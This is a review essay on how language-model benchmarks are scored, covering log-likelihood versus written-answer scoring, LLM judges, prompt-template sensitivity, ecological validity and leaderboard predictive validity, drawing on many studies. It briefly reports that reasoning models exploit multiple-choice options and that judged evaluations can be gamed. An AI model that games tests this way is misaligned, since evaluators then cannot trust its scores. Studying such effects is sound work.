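A program can mark written answers with little computation by searching for a pattern such as "Final answer:". *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used rules adapted from lm-eval to mark zero-shot answers from 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 tests. On the multiple-choice tests, the rules understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by almost 24 percentage points, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places, even though the rules marked its answers almost without error, because other models lost marks they deserved.

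Nearly all of Qwen's lost marks came from answers that the scoring program extracted but failed to match to the answer key. Llama-3 70B lost about 30 points on open maths problems, mainly because it did not follow the requested format. Language can also affect scoring. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a marking script for a multilingual maths test that treats the full stop as the decimal point, although French and German use a comma.

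An LLM judge handles varied wording better, but only if it is a capable model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a judge with 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, judged 98.6% of MMLU answers correctly, while one with 0.6 billion judged about 50% correctly. On a test where models answer from a passage of text, the larger judge was correct 81.1% of the time. The judges were checked against another language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time.

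A judge's marks also depend on whether it has the answer key. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the rule-based marks on the maths problems was 0.98 when Chandak and colleagues gave it the correct answers and 0.72 when they didn't. Many questions from users have no key, so a result for short factual answers is weak evidence of how well a judge would mark a cover letter.

Some test questions also cannot be converted, because they depend on their options. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half the questions in the two tests they converted, and those that remained were weighted towards science and maths. They did not test whether a model could gain marks by being vague or giving several answers, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, as a safeguard. They also found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, but in their multiple-choice runs the models wrote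 out their reasoning, which costs much more than the harness's log-likelihood scoring.

For short factual answers, a good judge with an answer key now looks more trustworthy than either a pattern search or log-likelihood scoring. But few of these critics want to abolish multiple choice. Balepur and co-authors say judging replies to real requests is hard to do in every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-text performance as long as models reasoned only before they saw the options. The harness's default log-likelihood tests allow no reasoning.

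### The product and the person

Even with perfect scoring, the harness would test the model on its own, but people use models inside products. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) argues that evaluation should be about the gap between what a technology can do and what people need where they use it.

These tests lack what is usually called ecological validity, the extent to which performance on a test predicts behaviour in real settings. The term comes from psychology. In *Ecological Validity* (2026), Schmuckler traces it to Egon Brunswik, who used it in the 1940s and 1950s for how reliably a sensory cue indicates the object behind it. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning applied the term to tests of systems that people control through language in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020). They complained that researchers had collected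 large amounts of data at the expense of naturalness and relevance to real uses.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide ecological validity into three parts, following Schmuckler's earlier work:

- **Content** is what goes into the model. ARC supplies a complete, carefully edited question. A child might type "why did my ice crack when i put it in coke".
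- **Task** is what the model has to do. On ARC it has to rank a few short answers. The child wants an explanation at the right level, and perhaps another one after saying "i dont get it".
- **Context** is the setting in which the exchange takes place. The harness sends a bare prompt, while a chat app may add hidden instructions, earlier messages and search results. The same question could get a different answer in each.

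A test can use realistic questions in an artificial setting. If researchers collected a thousand real questions from children and ran them through an API, the content would be natural, but the context would still be wrong. Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own questions, but on the Arena's website rather than in the products they normally use.

The user matters too, since a correct reply helps only if they understand it. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) notes that health tests involve assumptions about how people will interact with a model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model tests, had its reviewers consider "would a person really use a model in this way?" for each test.

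A test that does not resemble real use may still predict performance in it. An eye chart looks nothing like a road, but it can still help show who should not be driving. Schmuckler warns that researchers use ecological validity as a checkbox to approve their own work or as a way to attack other people's. The useful complaint is that a specific difference between the test and real use makes the score misleading.

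A strong practical reply is that tests of whole products are slow and hard to repeat. Wang and colleagues wanted to run the six tests from Hugging Face's first leaderboard, 28,659 questions in all, on commercial chatbots through the chatbots' websites. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid looking like bots. At that rate, one pass through the full set would take about 24 days, and they wanted five passes, so they used a selection of 858 questions instead.

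Even then they could not confirm that a website and the matching API were running the same model. Companies can change a chatbot without notice, and their terms may forbid automated use of the website. Wang and her co-authors call such audits "brittle and difficult to reproduce". A study that includes users would also have to recruit them. By contrast, anyone who has a model's weights and the right version of the harness can rerun an old lm-eval test.

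### Asking leaderboards to show that they predict

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards show predictive validity, meaning the correlation between how systems rank on the leaderboard's own tests and how they rank on tests outside it. This check doesn't require a study of users. The paper covers agents, AI systems that plan and use tools over many steps, with examples from industrial maintenance, and does not study multiple-choice tests.

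They would measure predictive validity with three kinds of new test. The mildest holds back some tasks of the same sort. A harder one moves to a different type of equipment, such as from chillers to hydraulic pumps. The most severe rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. Each system would then get a score of this form:

```
PV = α × (average score) − β × (instability of rank) − γ × (unevenness across tasks)
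```

"Instability" is how much the system's rank varies across the new kinds of test, and "unevenness" is the spread of its scores from task to task. Patel, El Maghraoui and their co-authors haven't yet run the study that would set the weights α, β and γ, but they have named results that would count against their position. For instance, they would accept that there was little to worry about if rankings on the old and new tests correlated at 0.85 or more for at least two of the three kinds of new test.

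Their main evidence is a 2025 competition that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Of the 149 teams that registered, 24 earned a public score above zero. Every team used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams improved the planning instructions in one track and the software that carried out the plan in the other. They could see their scores on 11 public scenarios while they worked. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar equipment.

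| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average private score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and private | 0.69 | -0.13 |

In planning, the public scores were too high, but the teams mostly kept their order. In execution, the average barely moved, but the order changed a lot. The public leader dropped from 73% to 45%, and two teams rose from 45% to 64%. A leaderboard can therefore accurately predict how well systems will do on average and still be useless for choosing among them.

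Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 13 teams and 11 scenarios, where one more success moves a score by about nine points. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% confidence interval for the execution correlation of roughly -0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. Because the model never changed, the competition also provides no evidence about whether a test can rank models.

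The proposal would be easy to apply to lm-eval. A leaderboard that ranked models on ARC could also report how closely that ranking matched one based on newly written science questions or on rewordings of the same questions. But this would still only compare test results with other test results. Patel, El Maghraoui and their co-authors acknowledge that they have no data linking their measures to workplace results, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

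### The questions in dispute

Defenders and critics agree that the default tests don't look like ordinary use. They disagree about how much that matters, which depends on several questions of fact:

- Is the option with the highest log-likelihood usually the answer the model would have written? If it is, the complaint about scoring loses most of its force.
- Does changing the wording of the prompt change which model comes out ahead? If every model gained or lost about the same amount, the ranking would survive.
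- Do the models with the highest scores also write the replies that people prefer?
- When compression damages a model's replies, does its score fall too?
- Does an advantage on the test last once the model is inside a chat product and an ordinary person is asking the questions?

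## Whether the most probable option is the answer a model would write

Given the question about France's capital with four lettered options, an instruction-tuned model may reply "Sure! The answer is B, Paris." Letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters as the next token instead of using that reply. The letters may all be much less probable than "Sure". The score can represent the model's written answers only if the most probable letter is usually the one the model would give by the end of its reply.

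Suppose that a reply which opens with a letter sticks to it. The chance that the model ends up choosing B is then:

```
P(chooses B) = P("B" comes first) + Σ P(opening) × P(chooses B | opening)
```

The sum covers every other way to begin, such as "Sure", "The answer is" or a refusal. Letter scoring uses only the term before the sum. If the model nearly always starts with a letter, the sum is close to zero and leaving it out makes almost no difference. If the model nearly always starts with "Sure", the harness compares four tiny probabilities that hardly affect what users read. "B", the letter for Paris, may still score highest, because a model that favours Paris after "Sure" may also favour "B" at the start, but this isn't guaranteed.

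The harness's default MMLU prompt makes this less of a problem. It has no chat markers and ends in "Answer:", so a letter is a likely next token even for a model that would give a longer answer in conversation.

### One answer in many wordings

Option-text scoring, the default for ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, has a different weakness. A model spreads its probability over every string it could write next, and many of those strings mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and only "whirlpool bath" makes sense. But a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a sensible answer that isn't an option. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "puddle", and the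 model gets the question wrong, even though in a chat it would have written "a bathtub" and satisfied the user.

An option's wording can change the result even when its meaning stays the same. According to Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises each option's probability:

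```
score = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | neutral phrase)
```

The neutral phrase is something like "the answer is:", with no question before it. With invented numbers, "puddle" might have a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.04% after the neutral phrase, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of 10. "Whirlpool bath" might have 0.1% and 0.001%, which gives a score of 100, so the rarer phrase scores higher. The third kind of accuracy in the ARC Challenge task described earlier uses the same idea.

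Holtzman and colleagues found that this rule beat the usual ones on most of their tests, but not on all of them. These are the zero-shot scores of the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Raw probability | Average log-likelihood per token | Relative to neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

A different rule gives the highest score on each test, and the choice of rule changes the HellaSwag score by almost 24 points. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. However, on each of these three tests, all three rules ranked the four models in the same order. These models differ greatly in ability, though, so almost any rule would probably have ranked them the same way.

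Competition between wordings doesn't always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which it cannot:

```
P(all strings that are not options) < P(top option) − P(second option)
```

If the total probability of all strings other than the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the top option would still win even if all those strings were rewordings of the second. Suppose that, with the options listed in the prompt, a model gives "B" 70% and "C" 20%, and only 5% goes to anything other than the four letters. The gap is 50 points, so rewordings couldn't change the winner. With no list in the prompt, the top two option texts might have 3% and 1%, with about 95% on other strings. The top option could then be the model's real answer, or it could have won only because of how it was worded,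 and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Letter scoring therefore avoids this problem by listing the options. But as the paper's title states, putting more probability on the options does not always improve accuracy.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the written choice. They gave six instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions zero-shot, with an instruction to "only give a single letter", and shuffled the options ten times. They recorded the most probable letter at the start of each reply. Then they let the model write, and used a trained classifier to identify which option it had chosen. Soon afterwards Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, ran a similar comparison that included Google's Gemma 7B, which is the last row here:

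| Instruction-tuned model | Mismatched answers | MMLU score, first token | MMLU score, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 | 50.8 |

The two methods disagree much more on individual answers than on overall scores. Mistral 7B v0.1 wrote an answer that differed from its most probable letter on 15% of the questions, but its two scores are less than a point apart because some of those differences gained it marks and others lost them. The most probable letter is therefore a less reliable guide to which questions a model gets wrong than to its total score.

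Gemma scored low because it usually began its replies with "Answer:", which put the letter after the position used for letter scoring. Wang and colleagues also tried scoring the third token for Gemma and the second for the Llama models, whose replies start with a space. This made the choices only slightly more stable when the questions were altered, and they were still less stable than the written answers.

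Refusals cause another kind of mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero. Its first-token score still included credit for answers that no user would have received. On survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues found that the same model's mismatch rate reached 66%, and refusals were an important reason.

An example in the prompt could also sway the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt included a made-up question answered with "C", the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time. Its written choices were spread more evenly.

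The six models in the first study rank in the same order whether they are scored on the most probable option or on the answer they write. Adding Gemma lowers the rank correlation to 0.89, because Gemma rises from seventh to fifth when it can write its answer. Among the four smaller models in the second study, the correlation is only 0.4, again entirely because of Gemma.

These models are now old, and the same studies suggested that the problem would shrink as models got better at following instructions. Llama 2's mismatch rate was 51% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 70 billion.

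The wording of the instruction also affects the mismatch. On the survey questions, the mismatch fell for five of the six models when the instruction was to start with a single letter rather than just to select an option. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also reports inconsistencies in how researchers evaluate models on multiple-choice questions.

Letter scoring can therefore be a fair measure of quick answers if the prompt leads the model to start with a letter. It provides little information about the reasoning models that many people now use. Their replies start with a long chain of thought, so the probability of "B" as the first token is hard to interpret.

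### Ranking statements and choosing from a list

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 95 open models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and 88,910 questions from ten datasets, including ARC. They had a language model turn each option into a statement, such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and "The capital of France is Paris". Then they calculated each statement's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text:

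```
perplexity = exp( −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(token | tokens before it) )
```

N is the number of tokens in the statement. The statement with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. In a separate run, each model received the question with its lettered options and an instruction to write only the correct letter.

Accuracy rose slowly with model size when the statements were ranked, and levelled off well below the best written results. It rose steeply when models wrote the letter of their answer. Small models often did worse writing a letter than under ranking, while large models did far better. Instruction tuning lowered the model size at which writing a letter became more accurate, but had little effect on the ranking scores.

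Bondielli and colleagues think that instruction tuning mostly teaches models to turn preferences they already have into answers in the requested form. Part of the gap may also come from the list, since a model that sees all the options can compare them. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from a list resembles an easier task. For most models, the best two statements had almost the same perplexity, so a small difference in wording could decide the result.

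The harness doesn't rank statements like these in its default tasks. But in a control with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues put the question and all its options in the prompt and scored each option as a continuation, which is close to the harness's MMLU task. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for written choices, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58).

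The use of probabilities does not in itself seem to cause the slow rise seen with statements. A developer who trains a larger model can expect its letter score to improve at roughly the same rate as the accuracy of the answers it writes when told to pick a letter.

It is less reassuring for anyone comparing two particular models, because two measures can have the same average trend and still disagree a good deal about individual models. In the control, the correlation between the likelihood scores and the written scores was only 0.54. If both followed a bell curve, they would put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 68% of the time. Agreement should be easy across such a wide range of models, from 0.135 to 67 billion parameters. The correlation may be low partly because instruction-tuned models got the prompt designed for base models in this control, which may have lowered some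 of their written scores.

The result for statements also has some bearing on option-text scoring, as a little algebra shows. Suppose that every statement for a question opens with the same n tokens, such as "The capital of France is", and ends with an option of m tokens. Its average log probability, leaving out the full stop, is:

```
(S + L) ÷ (n + m)
```

S is the log probability of the shared opening, and L is the option's log-likelihood after that opening. If all the options have the same number of tokens, the statement with the lowest perplexity is the one with the highest L, so choosing it is the same as option-text scoring with an unfinished sentence as the prompt.

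So the levelling-off might also affect ARC and PIQA scores. But real options differ in length, and some statements have the answer in the middle, where it changes the probabilities of the words that follow. The default ARC prompt also contains a question and "Answer:" rather than half a sentence. Bondielli and colleagues did not test that format, so their result is a reason to distrust large models' option-text scores, but it doesn't measure how wrong those scores are.

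### When a chat template makes the score worse

Adding the chat template a model was trained on can greatly lower its score under letter scoring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-14B answered 1,000 MMLU questions under four set-ups. When the model wrote its answers with the chat template on, it scored 77.2% zero-shot and 75.2% with five solved examples. Letter scoring gave 75.8% with a plain prompt and five examples, but 21.1% with the chat template, which is slightly worse than guessing.

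With 1,000 questions, each of the three higher scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among them mean little. The fall to 21.1% is too large to be chance, and lost knowledge of the school subjects doesn't explain it either, because the model could still write the correct answers with the same template.

A chat template changes what the model is likely to write next. A plain prompt ends in "Answer:", and the obvious continuation is a letter. A chat prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where a chat model may have learned to begin with a friendly phrase, a restatement of the question or some reasoning. The harness still scores the answer letters at the start of the turn, so the template can move the measurement further from where the model gives its answer, even though it makes the prompt closer to real use.

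This complicates EleutherAI's advice to check for a missing chat template when an instruction-tuned model does badly. For written answers, adding the template is usually sensible. However, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* that three Qwen models using the template fell short of published maths scores at every level of difficulty when replies stopped after 50 tokens. For letter scoring, a low score may be a reason to remove the template. The safest course is to read a few replies and see where the letter appears, as Verma also recommends.

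The effect varies so much between models that no fixed correction would make their scores comparable. Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter scoring with the template, and found a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, compared with 56 for Qwen. Under this set-up, a Mistral model that gets about half the questions right would rank far above the Qwen model, even though the Qwen model writes correct answers to three-quarters of them.

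Verma did not establish why the models differ, but suggests several possible causes, including how each model splits answer letters into tokens. The exact figures come from a single author's book, so they need confirmation from others. The general pattern is easier to believe because it matches what happened to Gemma in 2024.

The most useful figure for judging default harness scores is 75.8%. It comes from a plain prompt with letter scoring, as in the default MMLU task, and is within a point of the score for written answers with the same number of examples. But the default task is zero-shot, and Verma did not test letter scoring with a plain zero-shot prompt.

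### How close the score is to written accuracy

Most of these comparisons still include the options in the prompt, whereas someone who asks for the capital of France rarely lists four candidates. A second difference between letter scores and ordinary use is therefore that the model chooses an answer instead of producing one.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) measures this second gap with 150 news questions and six commercial models. Each model answered every question twice, once with five options and once without. Accuracy was about 11% higher with the options for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4 and 22% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, seems to have relied more on eliminating wrong options.

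Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 tests, with and without answer options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this. The wrong option a model picked was also often a poor guide to the mistake it had made, which is a problem for anyone who uses multiple-choice errors to decide what to fix.

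Chandak and colleagues made the most careful check of written answers against human marking. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. People, often using web searches and calculators, marked 800 written replies from four models. Chandak and colleagues then kept the questions that both markers thought had a single answer and made sense without options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

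Answer matching, in which a second model compares the reply with the answer key, agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring agreed with them much less. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% when models had to answer without seeing the options, and the best model got 60%.

The models wrote out those multiple-choice answers, so the human study does not test the harness's log-likelihood scoring. The closest evidence on option-text scoring is the near-chance agreement of 0.07 in their maths experiment, which tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest questions in a competition maths set. A model usually has to work through such problems before it can answer, and option-text scoring gives it no chance to do so. Simple facts like "Paris" need no working out, so the method could do much better on them. The result is strong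 evidence against using option-text scoring for hard maths, but weak evidence about how well it works on ARC.

The same experiment shows that a method can produce nearly the right total while often differing on which questions the model could answer. When Qwen judged each option separately as true or false, its estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement on individual questions was only 0.43.

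A default score therefore doesn't reliably predict a model's accuracy in use, and the direction of the error depends on the task. On MMLU, scoring by letter can understate how accurately a chat model would choose among the options in a written answer, while listing the options overstates how accurately it would answer without them. These errors may partly cancel, but that can't be assumed. On ARC, the model isn't shown the options, but its score can still be too low because different wordings of an answer compete for probability and because the model can't reason before answering.

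Written scores can also be wrong, because they depend on the rule for extracting the answer from the reply. In another of Verma's experiments, one unchanged set of maths replies scored from 54.6% to 90.4% under different rules. When a default score is lower than a written score, someone has to read the replies to find out which is wrong.

### Whether the same models come out ahead

Errors in models' scores would matter less if they affected every model equally. Chandak and colleagues tested this by ranking 17 models with multiple choice and then with answer matching, which requires a model to produce an answer rather than choose one. The order changed noticeably. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a Llama 70B model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout dropped. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude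 3.5 Haiku tended to climb, perhaps because their developers had tuned them for conversation.

Some of these changes were statistically significant, so noise does not explain all of them. But the rankings cover only the questions that make sense without answer options, so rankings on the full tests might have changed more or less. The models wrote their answers in both conditions, so these changes do not include any reordering that log-likelihood scoring would cause.

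The evidence supports using letter scoring for rough rankings. It kept six models in order in 2024, and in Bondielli and colleagues' control, letter scores rose with model size much as written scores did. It is a poor way to choose between two models of similar ability. A single incompatible template can also rank a good model last, so the set-up is the first thing to check when a letter score is surprisingly low.

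There is much less evidence on rankings from option-text scoring. The GPT-3 results show that it can rank models of very different sizes under any of three scoring rules. The maths experiment scored only one model, so it provides no ranking. A fairer test of the default ARC score would compare how it ranks a few dozen instruction-tuned models of similar size with how they rank when they write answers to the same questions without options.

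## Whether a different prompt template changes the ranking

The default template is only one way to lay out a question, so its ranking would mean little if another reasonable template ordered the models differently. In 2024, this seemed to happen easily. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 open models on MMLU in lm-eval with its usual letter scoring, then repeated the test with small changes. Some models moved by as many as eight places in the ranking.

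They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap:

| Change to the MMLU test | Kendall's tau with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| $, &, # and @ instead of A, B, C and D | 0.69 |
| Rare characters instead of A, B, C and D | 0.73 |
| Correct answer always first | 0.45 |
| Correct answer always second | 0.53 |
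| Correct answer always third | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always last | 0.85 |
| Small changes to the wording | above 0.9 |

The paper describes a rescaled version of tau, but recalculating from its published scores gives the ordinary one.

Llama 2 7B tends to pick A. Its score rose from 41.8% to 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, which moved it from last place to first, and fell to 23.4% when the correct answer was always D. Replacing the letters with rare characters dropped Yi-6B from third place to seventh or eighth, and so did scoring the text of the options instead of the letters. Alzahrani and colleagues wondered whether Yi-6B's developers had overfitted it to the test's usual style, but couldn't check because its training data is private.

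Rewording the prompt changed the ranking much less than changing the labels, the position of the correct answer or the scoring method. Deleting the name of the subject, or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

Other studies from the same period found larger effects from format and wording. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much a typical change of format matters. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found, across more than 6.5 million test instances, that paraphrasing an instruction could change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language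 Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, reviews both studies.

### Whether the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued instead, in *Flaw or Artifact?*, that a new template often leaves the model's answer unchanged but causes it to be scored incorrectly. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six tests, with 12 templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral). The other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

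On the three multiple-choice tests, the open models were scored once by log-likelihood and once on written answers, which an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with the answer key.

The templates label the options differently, for example as "A)", "[A]" or "Option 1". Five of the 12 also ask for a reply in a set form, such as "The answer is [choice]". A reply in that form does not start with the label, so checking for the label at the start leads to the first-token mismatch described earlier. Depending on the template, Gemma 2's log-likelihood accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, which is no better than guessing, to 90%.

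Its written answers averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation across templates of about half a point. The paper's text gives their range as 0.17, or 17 points, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The figures in the paper's table allow a range of about two points at most, so 0.17 may be a typo for 0.017.

To measure how much the ranking depended on the template, Hua and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every two templates and took the mean:

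| Test | Log-likelihood, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The judge gave steadier rankings on all three tests, but rank correlations over four models are coarse because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. A mean of 0.92 would result if nine templates gave one order and the other three swapped the same two neighbours. Something like this probably happened on ARC-Challenge, where Llama and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, with Qwen at 85.9% and Gemma higher still.

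Adding the three commercial models makes the rankings look more stable, partly because a single swap among seven models lowers the figure by less than 0.04. The commercial models were also stronger on ARC-Challenge, so few templates would rank them below the small ones. The middle column is more relevant to someone choosing among small open models. Its figure of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond means the template still changed the order a good deal on hard questions, even with a judge.

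Rule-based marking can also be stable if the rules are good. On competition maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave a mean correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. On questions about long stories, the correlation was 0.59 when the usual program marked answers by counting shared words, and 0.87 when the judge marked them.

Hua and colleagues checked the judge against people, because a judge that is too lenient could make rankings look stable. Three students marked one model's written answers to 50 questions from each test, under all 12 templates. Agreement between their majority verdicts and the judge's was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The students gave the same mark to the answers from all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA-Diamond.

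This is good evidence that the judge marked individual answers correctly, but it doesn't directly check the rankings, because the students marked only one model per test. It also means that for about a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. These changes can cancel out in a model's total score, but that doesn't help someone who asks a single question.

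If Hua and colleagues are right, prompt wording still affects users less than harness scores suggest. A person who reads "I have chosen option B" knows which option the model chose, but letter scoring may miss it. The default score would then measure the model less reliably than a judged answer. All 12 templates in their experiment list the options, so it is closer to the default MMLU task than to the default ARC task. Even on the MMLU task, this scoring problem should be smaller than with their worst templates, because the MMLU prompt ends in "Answer:".

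### Rankings based on written answers

Studies from 2026 found that rankings based on written answers change when the prompt does, mostly among models that were already close. Scoring is therefore not the whole problem.

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for choosing language models for German public administration. To check how much their prompts mattered, they had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents using a generic prompt, their normal prompt and a more specific one. Each model's overall score was the average of two measures of similarity to a reference summary and an LLM judge's rating of factual correctness.

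Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.68, so about 84% of model pairs kept their order. Some models moved by as many as seven places, but these shifts were mostly in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate under all three prompts.

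The specific prompt asked for four sections modelled on the reference summaries, so it was a somewhat different request, and some of the reordering may reflect how well models follow a layout. The judge's ratings gave steadier rankings than either similarity measure, which fits Hua and colleagues' argument. However, the models also differed more on factual correctness, which made them easier to rank.

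In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used lm-eval, but told the models to write the letter of their answer on the multiple-choice tests. They compared six open models from the Llama and Qwen families before and after changing the prompts without changing their meaning. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, counting any swap, however small. The zero-shot rank correlation with the original ranking was about 0.9 when they split words or added spaces around punctuation, but about 0.65 when they padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines.

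Even the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the open models' scores by only 1.2 points or less on average. Among word-level changes, such as adding typos, the worst lowered their scores by 7 to 9 points. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 22 points. GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, lost more from paraphrasing than the open models did, 5.7 points. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and they point out that a language model may tidy a question up and make it easier.

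Users make typos, so that loss would affect them. Testing with the default template can't measure it because the test questions have no typos. A model that ranks first on those questions may rank second for someone typing quickly on a phone.

In Sadrieh's thesis, two very small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. With about six templates per dataset, chance alone would give at least 16%. The models were a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen with 0.6 billion, both fine-tuned on a wide range of tasks. If the pattern holds for larger models, no single template can show every model at its best, and a default will favour some models over others.

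Some of Sadrieh's results also conflict with those of Hua and colleagues. Sadrieh scored fine-tuned models both by how much their written answers overlapped with the answer key and by which answer option had the highest log-likelihood. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with log-likelihood scoring. The same option can remain the most likely even when a new wording changes what the model writes, so log-likelihood scoring can hide a model's sensitivity to wording as well as exaggerate it.

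The replies Sadrieh inspected by hand were in the right format, so the result doesn't seem to come from word-overlap scoring penalising correct answers in unexpected words. On one test with two options, the models always wrote one of the two, and the template changed which one. The results are compatible with Hua and colleagues' if log-likelihood scores change most when a template moves the answer away from the position being scored. Sadrieh's models had learned to answer directly, so their answers would rarely have moved in this way.

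Prompt wording therefore affects how models behave as well as how they are scored, and users will notice some of that effect. But the large swings in log-likelihood scores are a poor estimate of how much they will notice.

### The judge's own prompt

An LLM judge also needs a prompt, and changing it can change the judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a rebuilt version of a study the three had withdrawn, raises this as a question that Hua and colleagues left open. The researchers gave 25 judges 880 items to assess, each with two differently worded instructions, such as one asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asking whether it was "accurate".

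A judge can also disagree with itself when it gets the same instruction twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this separately and subtracted it:

```
cost of rewording = agreement when repeated − agreement when reworded
```

| What the judge decides | Cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Which of two replies people preferred | 4.5 |
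| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 |

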